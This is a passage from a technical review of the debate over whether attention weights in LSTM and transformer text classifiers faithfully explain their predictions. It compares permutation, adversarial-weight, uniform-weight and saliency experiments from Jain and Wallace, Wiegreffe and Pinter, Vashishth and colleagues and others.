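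The two studies disagree about how attention compares with the gradient when the vectors contain no context. Serrano and Smith found the two roughly level, but in Chrysostomou and Aletras's perceptron models, following the attention weights took twice as many deletions as following the gradient. The studies use different datasets, remove different things and compute attention differently. Chrysostomou and Aletras included scaled dot-product scores, which did worse than the additive kind that Serrano and Smith used. Removing context seems to make decisions easier to flip in both studies, but it is less certain that it also makes the attention weights a trustworthy ranking.

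### Where decision flips stop being useful

Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" the importance of a model's inputs and is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". They tested only one formula for the attention scores and only the final attention layer. They warn that attention might behave differently in the lower layers of large models and in models with many attention distributions side by side. Five years later, Serrano judged that work on other models, including transformers, had found "similarly mixed results". Jain and Wallace, working at the same time as Serrano and Smith, tested permuted and adversarial attention weights in recurrent classifiers and also found that predictions changed strikingly little. Serrano and Smith suggest that both sets of results may be partly explained by the way recurrent encoders mix information from different words.

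The first limitation Serrano and Smith list is that decision flips would probably be too coarse a signal for translation. Flips are informative in a classifier with five or ten classes because they are hard to cause. A translation model, however, chooses each word from a vocabulary of thousands, often with several near-synonyms scoring almost as high as the chosen word, so almost any disturbance might change its choice. Serrano and Smith thought that applying the method to translation would require a threshold for how large a change in the output distribution counts as meaningful.

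## Recurrent classifiers: permuted and adversarial weights

Whereas Serrano and Smith deleted some of a classifier's attention weights and kept the rest in their learned proportions, Jain and Wallace replaced the whole distribution. They shuffled the attention weights of trained recurrent classifiers, then searched for weights as different as possible from the learned ones that still gave the same prediction. Shuffling often changed the predictions little, and the search usually succeeded. Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations, at least in recurrent models. Wiegreffe and Pinter responded by training whole models to attend to other words, and their results partly supported that conclusion and partly challenged it.

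### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace first ran a test that does not change the attention weights. If attention shows which words matter, the weights should roughly agree with other measures of word importance. Seven of their datasets are for binary classification: the sentiment of film reviews (SST, which consists of single sentences, and IMDB), the topic of newsgroup posts and of news articles, mentions of adverse drug reactions in tweets, and two diagnoses from hospital discharge summaries. Two more, CNN news articles and the short artificial stories of bAbI, are for question answering. In the last, SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

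Jain and Wallace's main encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network. For comparison, they also used an averaging encoder, which transforms each word's vector separately, so the vectors contain no context.

They compared attention with two measures. The gradient measure is how fast the output changes as a word's input grows stronger or weaker, ignoring the direction of the change and holding the attention weights fixed. The leave-one-out measure is the total variation distance between the outputs with and without the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. A value of 0.37 means the rankings agree on 68.5% of pairs, and 0.65 means they agree on 82.5%.

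The table gives mean correlations with attention. Cells with several numbers give one for each predicted class or, for bAbI, one for each of its three tasks.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Drug reactions | 20 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
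| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Anemia | 2,188 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| CNN | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI | 8 / 67 / 421 | 0.23 / 0.17 / 0.30 | 0.23 / 0.11 / 0.31 | 0.66 / 0.84 / 0.76 |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.36 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.43 / 0.44 | 0.54 / 0.59 / 0.53 |

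Attention agrees with both measures better than chance with the LSTM, but not closely. The agreement is much closer with the averaging encoder on every dataset.

Part of this contrast follows from the arithmetic of the averaging encoder, where word i can reach the output only through αᵢhᵢ, so its gradient contains αᵢ as a factor. A heavily weighted word therefore tends to have a large gradient whatever the model has learned. In the LSTM, word i also affects the vectors at other positions, which have their own weights. The correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores was also higher for the averaging encoder, by about 0.375 on average. In a single-text model with this encoder, deleting a word has exactly the same effect as zeroing its weight and rescaling the others, because no other vector or score changes. Jain and Wallace, like Serrano and Smith, suspect that the trouble comes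 from the way the recurrent encoder mixes words.

Kendall's τ counts a disagreement about two irrelevant words as heavily as one about the two most important, and long texts contain many irrelevant words. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this weakness, but the same noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores. On average, those two agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2, except on SNLI. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) recommends Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves rather than their ranks. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) also tried Pearson correlation in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* and got similar results.

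Attention and feature importance may still agree well on the top-ranked words, which are the ones most people look at. Neely and Schouten (2020), in *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*, repeated the SST and IMDB comparisons and found slightly weaker correlations than the originals. They then trained models with sparse attention, which can set weights to exactly zero, and compared only the words with non-zero weights. The correlations rose to between 0.72 and 0.91 with the additive scoring formula that Jain and Wallace mainly used. With scaled dot-product scores they ranged from 0.01 to 0.65, so the improvement depends heavily on the scoring formula.

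Neely and colleagues question whether low agreement with other measures counts against attention. They compared attention with five newer methods of scoring words. In DistilBERT, a transformer, methods that did not share an implementation all correlated below 0.3 with one another, so attention's disagreement with them is weak evidence against it. This argument is less convincing for their LSTM. On IMDB, the five methods correlated with one another at 0.56 to 0.94, but with attention at only 0.20 to 0.25. Wiegreffe and Pinter had criticised the use of rank correlation in an earlier blog post, but in their paper they call the correlation part of Jain and Wallace's study convincing and object instead to the experiments that change the weights.

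### Shuffling the learned weights

For the permutation test, Jain and Wallace run a text through the trained model and store its hidden states, attention weights and output. They shuffle the weights among the positions, use the shuffled weights to average the same hidden states, and measure the total variation distance between the new output and the old. They repeat this 100 times for each text and plot the median distance against the text's largest original weight.

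Shuffling nearly equal weights would change little in any model, so the informative texts are those in which one word holds much of the attention. In these texts, a shuffle usually gives that word's weight to another word. Jain and Wallace found many such texts whose output hardly changed. In one negative film review, "waste" stands out in the attention heat map, and the model gives a probability of 0.01 that the review is positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006. The paper presents its results as density plots without averages, so it is hard to say what share of texts behave like this one.

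A small median means that the model produces nearly the same output whichever word receives the largest weight. This is expected if most of the hidden states already encode the predicted class, and it fits the finding by Mohankumar and colleagues that hidden states in recurrent encoders lie in a narrow cone.

The clearest exception was the diabetes task. Shuffling the attention weights changed the output a great deal when the model had predicted that a patient had diabetes, but little when it had predicted the opposite. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words indicate diabetes very reliably and that the prediction drops once attention moves off them. A negative prediction rests on the absence of such words, so no particular word needs attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter point to a second exception in the same plots, the CNN questions, where the model must pick one of the names in an article.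 Shuffling also made it considerably harder to preserve the output on that task.

### Searching for the most different weights

Random shuffles are unlikely to find the most extreme weights that a prediction can tolerate, so Jain and Wallace also searched for them directly. For each text, an optimiser looks for k distributions α⁽¹⁾, …, α⁽ᵏ⁾ that maximise

Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α) + (1 / (k(k − 1))) Σᵢ﹤ⱼ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

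on the condition that none of them moves the output by more than a total variation distance of ε. Here α is the learned distribution. The sum on the left drives the candidates away from it, and the sum on the right drives them away from each other. The tolerance ε is 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small changes spread over many possible answers add up to a larger distance. In practice the optimiser pays a penalty for exceeding the tolerance, and Jain and Wallace report the largest divergence among the candidates that stay within it.

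The search frequently came close to the maximum divergence of 0.69, which two distributions reach only when they put weight on entirely different words. The divergence was slightly lower when the original distribution had a high peak, but in every dataset the search found very different substitutes for some peaked distributions. Diabetes was again the exception, because the weights could change only slightly without affecting a positive prediction much, but could change a lot for a negative one.

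In the "waste" review, the search moved the attention to other words, most prominently "was", and left the output at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction. Another of their examples comes from bAbI, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) uses it to illustrate the problem. The text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The model attends to the second "garden". The search moved the attention to the first "garden", where John went, and the output changed by 0.003. This example is weaker evidence than it appears, because both positions hold the correct answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter make the same criticism of the question-answering examples in general.

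### Does the conclusion follow?

Jain and Wallace's argument holds only if the output really stays the same, the substitute weights are as valid an explanation of it as the learned ones, and two explanations that name different words cannot both be right.

A tolerance of 0.01 in the output probability restricts a confident model less than an undecided one. At a probability of 0.5, it allows the model's margin, the logarithm of the odds, to move by only 0.04. In the "waste" review, a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 would move the margin by 0.7, and the tolerance sets no limit on how far the margin can move as the model becomes more certain. The context vector can therefore change considerably while the probability barely changes. The problem remains because users see the probability, but an unchanged output is weak evidence that the model received unchanged information.

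Different weights can even give exactly the same output. The three-position classifier in the worked example above had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, margins of 1.0, 0.8 and −2.0, and a total margin of 0.64. Weights of 0, 0.943 and 0.057 also give 0.64, at a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.30 from the originals. Each position in this classifier contributes exactly its weight times its margin, so the learned weights are a correct part of the account of how the model reached 0.64, even though other weights would have given the same total. Longer texts allow many more alternatives. The T weights must already sum to 1, and matching a two-class output adds one more condition, which leaves T − 2 of them free, or 177 for an average IMDB review. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly find it unsurprising that a search with 179 numbers to adjust can keep a single output number unchanged.

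A divergence close to the maximum is more informative, because an almost entirely different set of positions must then produce the same output. The search fails on the diabetes predictions, where the evidence is in one place. When it succeeds, many positions must hold evidence for the same answer, as Serrano and Smith's removals also suggested.

Wiegreffe and Pinter object most to treating the substitute weights as equally valid explanations. They say that an attention distribution "is not a primitive", because the attention layer computes it with the same parameters for every text. To move the weight from "waste" to "was" in one review, training would have to change those parameters, which would also change the scores of similar vectors in thousands of other reviews. Jain and Wallace's search ignores this constraint, and they concede that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under the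 trained attention layer.

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, restate this objection using the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causal explanation, which requires an experimenter to change one variable while holding the other relevant ones constant. They argue that nobody can do this with attention in a deep network, and that attention is therefore not a causal explanation "by definition". This seems too strong for these classifiers. Jain and Wallace do hold the hidden states constant, and the output depends only on the hidden states and the weights. Their intervention stops the hidden states from determining the weights, but separating a variable from its usual causes is the normal way to find out what it does. The experiments therefore show the causal effect of changing the weights on the output layer's response, but not what a different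 trained model would have done.

The requirement that an explanation be unique is also doubtful. Wiegreffe and Pinter regard attention as *an* explanation, and finding a second one does not refute the first. If a review condemns a film in three places, a heat map that marks only one of them is incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace accept that a sufficient explanation may satisfy some users even if it isn't exhaustive, although they think a model should then highlight all the candidates. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the requirement for anyone who wants to understand how a model gets from inputs to outputs, rather than a plausible rationale. They therefore set out to test whether attention meets it, without detaching the weights.

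### Four tests on trained models

Wiegreffe and Pinter used Jain and Wallace's LSTM design and six of the two-class datasets. They first trained models with attention frozen to uniform weights. The columns headed "LSTM" in the table give the results as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. The other columns are for a later test.

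| Dataset | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, uniform | Context-free, uniform | Context-free, own weights | Context-free, LSTM's weights | Context-free, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
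| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – | – |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – | – |

On the two news datasets, uniform weights lowered the score by less than 0.01, so Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both. They kept SST as a borderline case, although its drop of 0.009 is barely larger than the 0.008 on 20 Newsgroups. Scrambling the weights of a model that can do without attention is a poor test of attention in general, but a heat map from such a model is exactly the kind that Jain and Wallace warn against.

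Wiegreffe and Pinter next measured how much attention weights vary when the same model is trained from different random starting values, a baseline that Jain and Wallace lacked. They compared eight models that differed only in those values. On SST, the attention distributions stayed surprisingly similar. On diabetes, the weights for negative cases varied widely from run to run, so the large divergences that the adversarial search found there are less remarkable than they seemed. This weakens the evidence from the search, but it doesn't support treating the heat maps as explanations, since two equally good models would highlight different words in the same patient's record.

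Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the learned weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They built a simple classifier that processes each word without context, and made it average the words with a fixed set of weights in both training and testing. The table shows that the classifier performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned for itself, and worst with uniform weights. This pattern holds on all four datasets, with margins from about 0.005 on SST to 0.35 on diabetes. The LSTM's weights must therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task.

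However, attention weights can be useful for the task without being faithful. The test scores the simple classifier against the correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg advise against when the question is how a model reached its output. An LSTM could in principle give high weights to informative words but base its prediction on information from other words that it has mixed into their hidden states. The result refutes the idea that the weights are arbitrary, but it doesn't establish that they show what the LSTM relied on.

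The last test answers the complaint about detached weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, the adversary, to give the same outputs as the original while attending elsewhere. For each text, its training minimises

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ‖α_b)

where ŷ and α are the output and the attention weights, a marks the adversary and b the original model. A larger λ puts more pressure on the attention to differ. With λ at 0, the adversary merely imitates the original's outputs. Because one set of parameters has to serve every text, the adversary cannot invent weights case by case. The table shows the average divergence of its attention from the original's, the average change in output, and F1.

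| Dataset | λ = 0: JSD / TVD / F1 | Best F1 with JSD above 0.4 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.098 / 0.012 / 0.779 | 0.409 / 0.015 / 0.775 | 0.646 / 0.051 / 0.690 |
| Anemia | 0.056 / 0.008 / 0.936 | 0.481 / 0.017 / 0.942 | 0.576 / 0.030 / 0.938 |
| IMDB | 0.043 / 0.011 / 0.906 | 0.405 / 0.014 / 0.906 | 0.615 / 0.022 / 0.905 |
| SST | 0.075 / 0.032 / 0.816 | 0.514 / 0.036 / 0.823 | 0.623 / 0.038 / 0.815 |

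Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can be manipulated, but considerably less easily than Jain and Wallace's search suggested. At the same divergence from the original attention, weights chosen separately for each text change the output less than a trained adversary's weights do. In one IMDB review, the search put all the attention on a single arbitrary word, while the adversary spread it over several.

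The results support Jain and Wallace more than that summary suggests. On IMDB, the adversary reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, and changed the output by 0.022 on average. Imitation alone accounted for 0.011 of that change, and F1 hardly moved. So for film reviews, there are complete, properly trained models that classify equally well but attend to mostly different positions.

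On diabetes, however, F1 fell from 0.779 to 0.690 as the divergence approached the maximum. Neely and Schouten suggested that adversaries should perform worse the more a model depends on its attention, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's results follow that pattern. Uniform weights lowered F1 most on diabetes, then on anaemia, IMDB and SST, and attention that diverged almost completely from the original lowered it in the same order. The evidence from four datasets is only suggestive, but the pattern would explain why the same experiment seems to discredit attention in one task and support it in another.

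Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a trained adversary is evidence against attention's faithfulness only if we assume that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. The adversary might take its evidence from different positions, in which case each heat map would be accurate for its own model. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the adversary's weights to the context-free classifier. On three of the four datasets it did far worse than with the original LSTM's weights (first table in this discussion of their work), and on SST and IMDB it did worse even than with uniform weights. The anaemia adversary's weights worked well, possibly because they had stayed closer to the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter take the poor results as a sign that the original attention had learned something meaningful that the adversary lost. But the adversary's LSTM may equally have moved the useful information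 to positions whose own words carry little of it. Its weights would then be a bad guide to words but still accurate about hidden states.

### The reply, and what the two sides came to agree on

Before their paper appeared, Wiegreffe and Pinter published their theoretical objections in a blog post, and the other side replied with its own post and a revised version of the original paper. In their joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) summarise that reply. The other side agreed that researchers should evaluate the attention mechanism as a whole, not the single heat map, but asked why they then keep showing heat maps for a handful of examples. It also agreed that a prediction may have several valid causes, but asked whether attention reveals which of them the model used. Finally, it admitted that the original paper had treated faithfulness as necessary for any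 explanation without making this clear enough.

It is hard to tell whether the heat map for a single sentence is misleading, because Wiegreffe and Pinter's better results are averages over whole datasets. Attention also only partly shows what the model based its prediction on, since the weights apply to hidden states and not to words.

In the talk, Jain and Wiegreffe agree that attention in LSTM networks can be a faithful explanation under conditions that depend on the dataset and the model. They also offer two readings of the trained adversaries. Where the output changes quickly as the attention diverges, the weights look hard to manipulate, which supports attention as a faithful explanation. But the changes are small in absolute terms and attention varies a good deal between random seeds, which is evidence against it. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive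 theoretical support for either position.

### Why use attention for this at all?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that the debate had overlooked the simpler question of why anyone should use attention rather than input saliency methods. Most of the papers are about which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Researchers had already designed saliency methods for that purpose, and Bastings and Filippova see no good reason for such a developer to prefer attention, which happens to supply one number per word.

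Saliency methods take into account the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas attention weights describe a single step in the middle, after the encoder has mixed the words. The simplest saliency method multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to a word's vector by the vector itself. Integrated gradients averages such gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, because a well-trained model's gradient can be close to zero even for an important word. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer. Occlusion works like the leave-one-out measure. Most of these methods add little computation, since they need at most one additional backward pass. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers test attention against gradients when they could simply use the gradients.

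Bastings and Filippova list several problems with saliency too. Deleting a word produces an input unlike the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange and not because the word was important. Some saliency methods have given unreliable results, and no list of word scores can fully explain a deep non-linear model. Neely and colleagues later found that saliency methods disagree with one another on DistilBERT, which makes it harder for a developer who gives up attention to choose among them. The argument for saliency over attention is strongest for the LSTM classifiers in this debate, where the main saliency methods largely agree with one another on sentiment and attention differs from all of them.

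Bastings and Filippova do not object to studying attention to understand its role in a network, or to using it for other purposes. In one experiment they cite, people completed a task faster when shown attention weights that a model had learned under supervision. Like Vashishth and colleagues, Bastings and Filippova doubt whether single-text classification was the right place to test attention, because translation models depend on it far more.

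## Uniform, random and permuted weights compared across tasks

Vashishth and colleagues tested whether single-text classifiers are a special case by replacing the attention weights in those classifiers, in models that read two texts, and in translation models. The single-text classifiers lost little accuracy, while the others typically lost about half their score or more. Vashishth and colleagues concluded that attention weights explain a model's output in two-text tasks and translation, but not in single-text classification. The contrast is large and consistent, but part of it comes from how the two-text models are built, and other experiments count against their explanation for it.

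### Tasks and scores

The single-text tasks use film reviews from SST and IMDB, Yelp ratings and AG News topics. The tasks with two texts are SNLI and MultiNLI, in which the model judges how a second sentence (the hypothesis) relates to a first (the premise), and question answering on CNN and bAbI. For translation between English and German, Vashishth and colleagues use Multi30k image captions and a collection of news commentary.

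The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in translation, where they are BLEU scores. If pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the human reference translation, then

BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

where B is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it is smaller. A perfect match scores 100. Because the formula multiplies the four shares, the score falls quickly once longer sequences stop matching. With shares of 0.5, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.004, half the words are in the reference, but BLEU is only 4.5.

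The table gives results for the additive attention of Bahdanau and colleagues. Losses are in points, with the loss relative to the original score in brackets.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform in training and testing | Uniform at test time only | Permuted at test time only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | 1.0 (1.2%) | 0.8 (1.0%) | 1.7 (2.0%) |
| IMDB | 90.7 | 0.8 (0.9%) | 6.3 (6.9%) | 5.1 (5.6%) |
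| AG News | 96.4 | 0.1 (0.1%) | 0.7 (0.7%) | 0.9 (0.9%) |
| Yelp | 66.7 | 0.5 (0.7%) | 6.3 (9.4%) | 7.8 (11.7%) |
| SNLI | 75.7 | 41.8 (55%) | 42.9 (57%) | 41.0 (54%) |
| MultiNLI | 61.1 | 26.6 (44%) | 28.7 (47%) | 27.6 (45%) |
| CNN | 63.4 | 30.8 (49%) | 55.9 (88%) | 54.8 (86%) |
| bAbI, first task | 96.1 | 44.4 (46%) | 63.4 (66%) | 67.8 (71%) |
| Multi30k (BLEU) | 31.3 | 10.4 (33%) | 29.4 (94%) | 29.7 (95%) |
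| News Commentary (BLEU) | 12.6 | 8.7 (69%) | 11.8 (94%) | 12.1 (96%) |

Vashishth and colleagues state that single-text models lose 0.1% of their accuracy on average when attention weights are uniform in both training and testing. The average loss in their results is actually 0.6% across the four datasets and two model designs (the second is hierarchical, like half of Serrano and Smith's models). The average losses they state for two-text tasks (49.5%) and translation (51.2%) closely match their results. Even with the corrected figure, the loss is much smaller for single-text tasks than for the other two.

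Random weights usually lowered performance about as much as uniform ones. The clearest exceptions are hierarchical models. On Yelp, random weights in training and testing lowered the hierarchical model's score by 3.0 points, while uniform weights lowered it by only 0.7. A likely reason is that random weights over a handful of sentences differ much more from equal weights than random weights over hundreds of words do.

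Small losses of accuracy can also be more serious than they look. The IMDB model misclassifies 9.3% of reviews with its original weights and 14.4% with permuted weights, so its errors increase by more than half. At least 5.1% of its decisions must have flipped, and probably more, since some flips would have corrected mistakes.

### With and without retraining

Training and testing a model with uniform attention weights shows whether the task needs learned attention. On IMDB, this lowers the score by 0.8 points. Replacing a trained model's attention weights with uniform ones only at test time shows how far the model depends on them, and this lowers the score by 6.3 points. Learned attention is hardly necessary for the task, but a model trained with it still depends on it to some extent.

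Neither procedure tests faithfulness on its own. Some of the test-time loss may only reflect unfamiliar context vectors. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, address the same problem in experiments that remove words. They mask the words that a measure ranks highest, retrain the model, and compare its performance with that of a model retrained after random masking. But the retrained model can learn to use other evidence. If a review calls a film "great" and also says the reviewer "really liked it", a retrained model can still classify the review without "great", even if the original model relied on that word.

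Madsen and colleagues reduce this problem by recomputing the ranking after each round of masking and retraining. If the measure is good, evidence left after one round should be masked in a later one. Across eight datasets, they found no measure that was consistently the most faithful, and the results varied with both the task and the model. Training with uniform weights has no comparable safeguard. A model that performs well with uniform weights may have learned to take its evidence from elsewhere, so we can infer little from its performance about how the normally trained model reaches its predictions.

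In translation, uniform weights give the decoder the same average of the source sentence at every step, so the model resembles older systems that compressed each sentence into one fixed vector. A model trained this way scores 20.9 BLEU on Multi30k but only 3.9 on News Commentary, perhaps because Multi30k's captions are short and fairly predictable. Making the weights uniform only at test time lowers the scores to 1.9 and 0.8.

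These figures probably exaggerate how much any single word depends on attention, because errors accumulate over the sentence and BLEU penalises the broken sequences heavily.

### Where the second text enters the model

On SNLI, retraining reduces the loss only from 42.9 points to 41.8. This is because of the model's design, which Vashishth and colleagues take from Jain and Wallace. Separate recurrent networks encode the premise and the hypothesis. The model uses the last hidden state of the hypothesis to compute attention weights over the premise, and the classifier receives only the weighted average of the premise's hidden states. The hypothesis can therefore affect the prediction only through the attention weights.

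With uniform weights, the classifier receives no information from the hypothesis, so it has to decide how two sentences are related after seeing only one of them, and retraining can't help. SNLI has three labels in roughly equal numbers, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy. The retrained model scores 33.9% on SNLI and 34.5% on MultiNLI. Vashishth and colleagues also tried a design in which the hypothesis encoder starts from the final state of the premise encoder, and its accuracy on SNLI also fell to 33.9%.

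Models need attention much less when information about the hypothesis can reach the classifier another way. In *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015) used a network that reads the premise and then the hypothesis, and classifies the pair from its final state. It reached 80.9% on SNLI without attention. Attention over the premise raised this to 82.3%, and computing separate weights for every word of the hypothesis raised it to 83.5%. In both attention models, the classifier also receives the final hidden state directly. Rocktäschel and colleagues warn that their attention weights need careful interpretation, because the model doesn't have to rely on the attended average alone.

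Learned attention adds 1.4 to 2.6 points on SNLI when the hypothesis has another route to the classifier, and over 40 when it doesn't. The larger difference mostly reflects the model losing one of its two inputs.

This also complicates the reading of heat maps. If attention is the only channel from the hypothesis, the weights have to encode all the information about it that the classifier needs. A model could learn to put most of its weight on the premise's full stop whenever the hypothesis contradicts the premise. Removing that weight would change the prediction, but the full stop would be a signal about the hypothesis, not the part of the premise that justified the answer. Large losses under uniform or permuted weights can't rule this out.

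Question answering models have the same structure, so with uniform weights the classifier gets no information about the question. But there is separate evidence that attention picks out the relevant words in this task. Mohankumar and colleagues found that removing hidden states, starting with those given the most attention, quickly changed the answers of ordinary LSTM models. The answer is usually a word or phrase in the passage, and the models attended to it.

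### Removing only the largest weight

Vashishth and colleagues also repeated Serrano and Smith's comparison of removing the largest weight with removing a random one in all three kinds of task. In single-text classification, removing the largest weight generally changed the output little more than removing the random one, even when the weights differed greatly in size. In two-text tasks and translation, removing the largest weight had a substantially greater effect.

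Removing the largest weight gives better evidence for faithfulness than the losses in the table, because it tests the position that a heat map highlights most strongly. It also leaves the other weights in their learned proportions, so it doesn't erase everything that the weights encode about the second text. But the results are reported as plots, without average effects or counts of decision flips, and the random-weight control is easy to pass when most weights are tiny.

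Vashishth and colleagues conclude from this test that attention correlates with measures of feature importance in two-text tasks and translation. However, the removal test compares only two positions at a time, and direct correlations are weaker in two-text tasks than in single-text ones. The Pearson correlation between attention and gradients, which Mohankumar and colleagues calculated in standard LSTM models, averages 0.64 over their eight single-text datasets and 0.41 over their six two-text datasets. For integrated gradients, the averages are 0.54 and 0.19. Their models answered fewer than half the questions correctly in two of the bAbI tasks, but leaving those out raises the two-text averages only to 0.48 and 0.28. The most heavily weighted word may well matter in two-text tasks, but there is no sign that attention scores the words as a whole more accurately there than in single texts.

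Permuting the weights also changed the output distribution considerably less for single texts than in the other tasks, as measured by median total variation distance. For single texts, this distance was small even when the largest weight was between 0.75 and 1.

### What human judges found

Vashishth and colleagues tested whether people could make sense of the weights by showing annotators 200 examples from IMDB and 200 from bAbI, half with learned weights and half with permuted ones. The annotators judged whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the model's prediction, and they agreed closely with one another. The table combines the reported categories.

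| | IMDB, learned | IMDB, permuted | bAbI, learned | bAbI, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top words judged relevant | 84% | 12% | 98.5% | 22% |
| Prediction correct | 91% | 84% | 98% | 24% |

The first row measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The second row, a small permutation test, is the only one that clearly separates the two tasks. Vashishth and colleagues in effect treat it as decisive, since they conclude that the IMDB weights don't explain the prediction even though annotators found them relevant 84% of the time. The human judgements therefore can't be evidence that the bAbI weights are faithful either.

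### Is attention over one text just a gate?

Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast between tasks by comparing attention with gating. A gate in a neural network multiplies a signal by a learned factor, usually between 0 and 1, and so controls how much of it passes. For an input X, a gated layer computes

f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X))

where ⊙ multiplies element by element and σ turns each score into a factor between 0 and 1. In a single-text classifier, the model computes the score of each hidden state hᵢ from hᵢ and fixed parameters. If f leaves X unchanged, g is the scoring function, and softmax replaces σ, the formula gives αᵢhᵢ. Vashishth and colleagues infer that single-text weights "cannot be interpreted as attention" and do not reflect the reasoning behind the prediction. The same reduction fails in other tasks, they argue, because the weights there also depend on a second text or on the decoder's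 state.

Attention is only loosely similar in form to a gate. An ordinary gate treats each position separately, whereas with softmax, raising one position's weight lowers the others. Attention can depend on a second text and still be a gate, because gates can depend on more than one input. An LSTM, for example, computes its gates from the current word and the previous hidden state.

A gate can still affect the output. If a gate let only "waste" through in a film review, the prediction would depend on "waste", and the gate's values would accurately describe that dependence. The formula does not imply that shuffling the weights should be harmless.

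Other experiments use the same formula but get different results. The diabetes task uses single texts, yet shuffling the attention weights greatly changed the positive predictions of Jain and Wallace's model, and uniform weights lowered the F1 score of Wiegreffe and Pinter's context-free classifier by 0.295. When Mohankumar and colleagues made the LSTM's hidden states less similar, shuffling the weights changed the output significantly, although it had changed the standard model's output little on several datasets. They also report that one two-text task, deciding whether two questions are paraphrases, gave results more like those for document classification. The standard model changed its answer only after they removed many hidden states, which they attribute to the need to read the whole question.

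A simpler explanation is that tasks differ in how much they require the model to select. Most reviews contain many words that indicate the same sentiment, so their average does too. A diabetes label may depend on a few words in a long document. The components of an LSTM's hidden states lie between −1 and 1, as do those in Wiegreffe and Pinter's context-free classifier. With uniform weights over T positions, changing one hidden state can therefore move any component of the average by at most 2/T. That is about 0.1 for a 19-word SST sentence and 0.001 for an average discharge summary of 1,858 words, where the other words can easily outweigh it.

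An LSTM can copy important evidence into many hidden states, which may be why uniform weights lowered its score on diabetes by only 0.069. Length alone doesn't determine the size of the drop. The anaemia summaries are even longer, yet the context-free classifier's score fell by only 0.047 on them, possibly because their evidence is spread over more words.

The gating argument does identify one real difference between tasks. Bastings and Filippova note that single-text attention has no query from the input, meaning no other text or state to compare each word with. The model applies the same scoring rule to every review, and an encoder could learn to do much the same job by giving unimportant words less distinctive vectors. It can't do this if a word's importance depends on a question it hasn't processed. This helps explain why single-text models recover so well when retrained, but a normally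 trained one may still depend on its learned weights, as the test-time losses on IMDB and Yelp suggest.

In self-attention, which transformers use, each word has its own set of weights over the words of the text. Vashishth and colleagues argue that these weights should matter even in single-text tasks, because each weight depends on two words and so is not a gate. They shuffled the attention weights of a trained translation transformer and of BERT, a pre-trained transformer that they had adapted to single-text and two-text tasks. As they shuffled more layers, performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task. Translation performance fell most when they shuffled the first step of the decoder or the attention from the decoder to the source, which almost stopped information from reaching the decoder.

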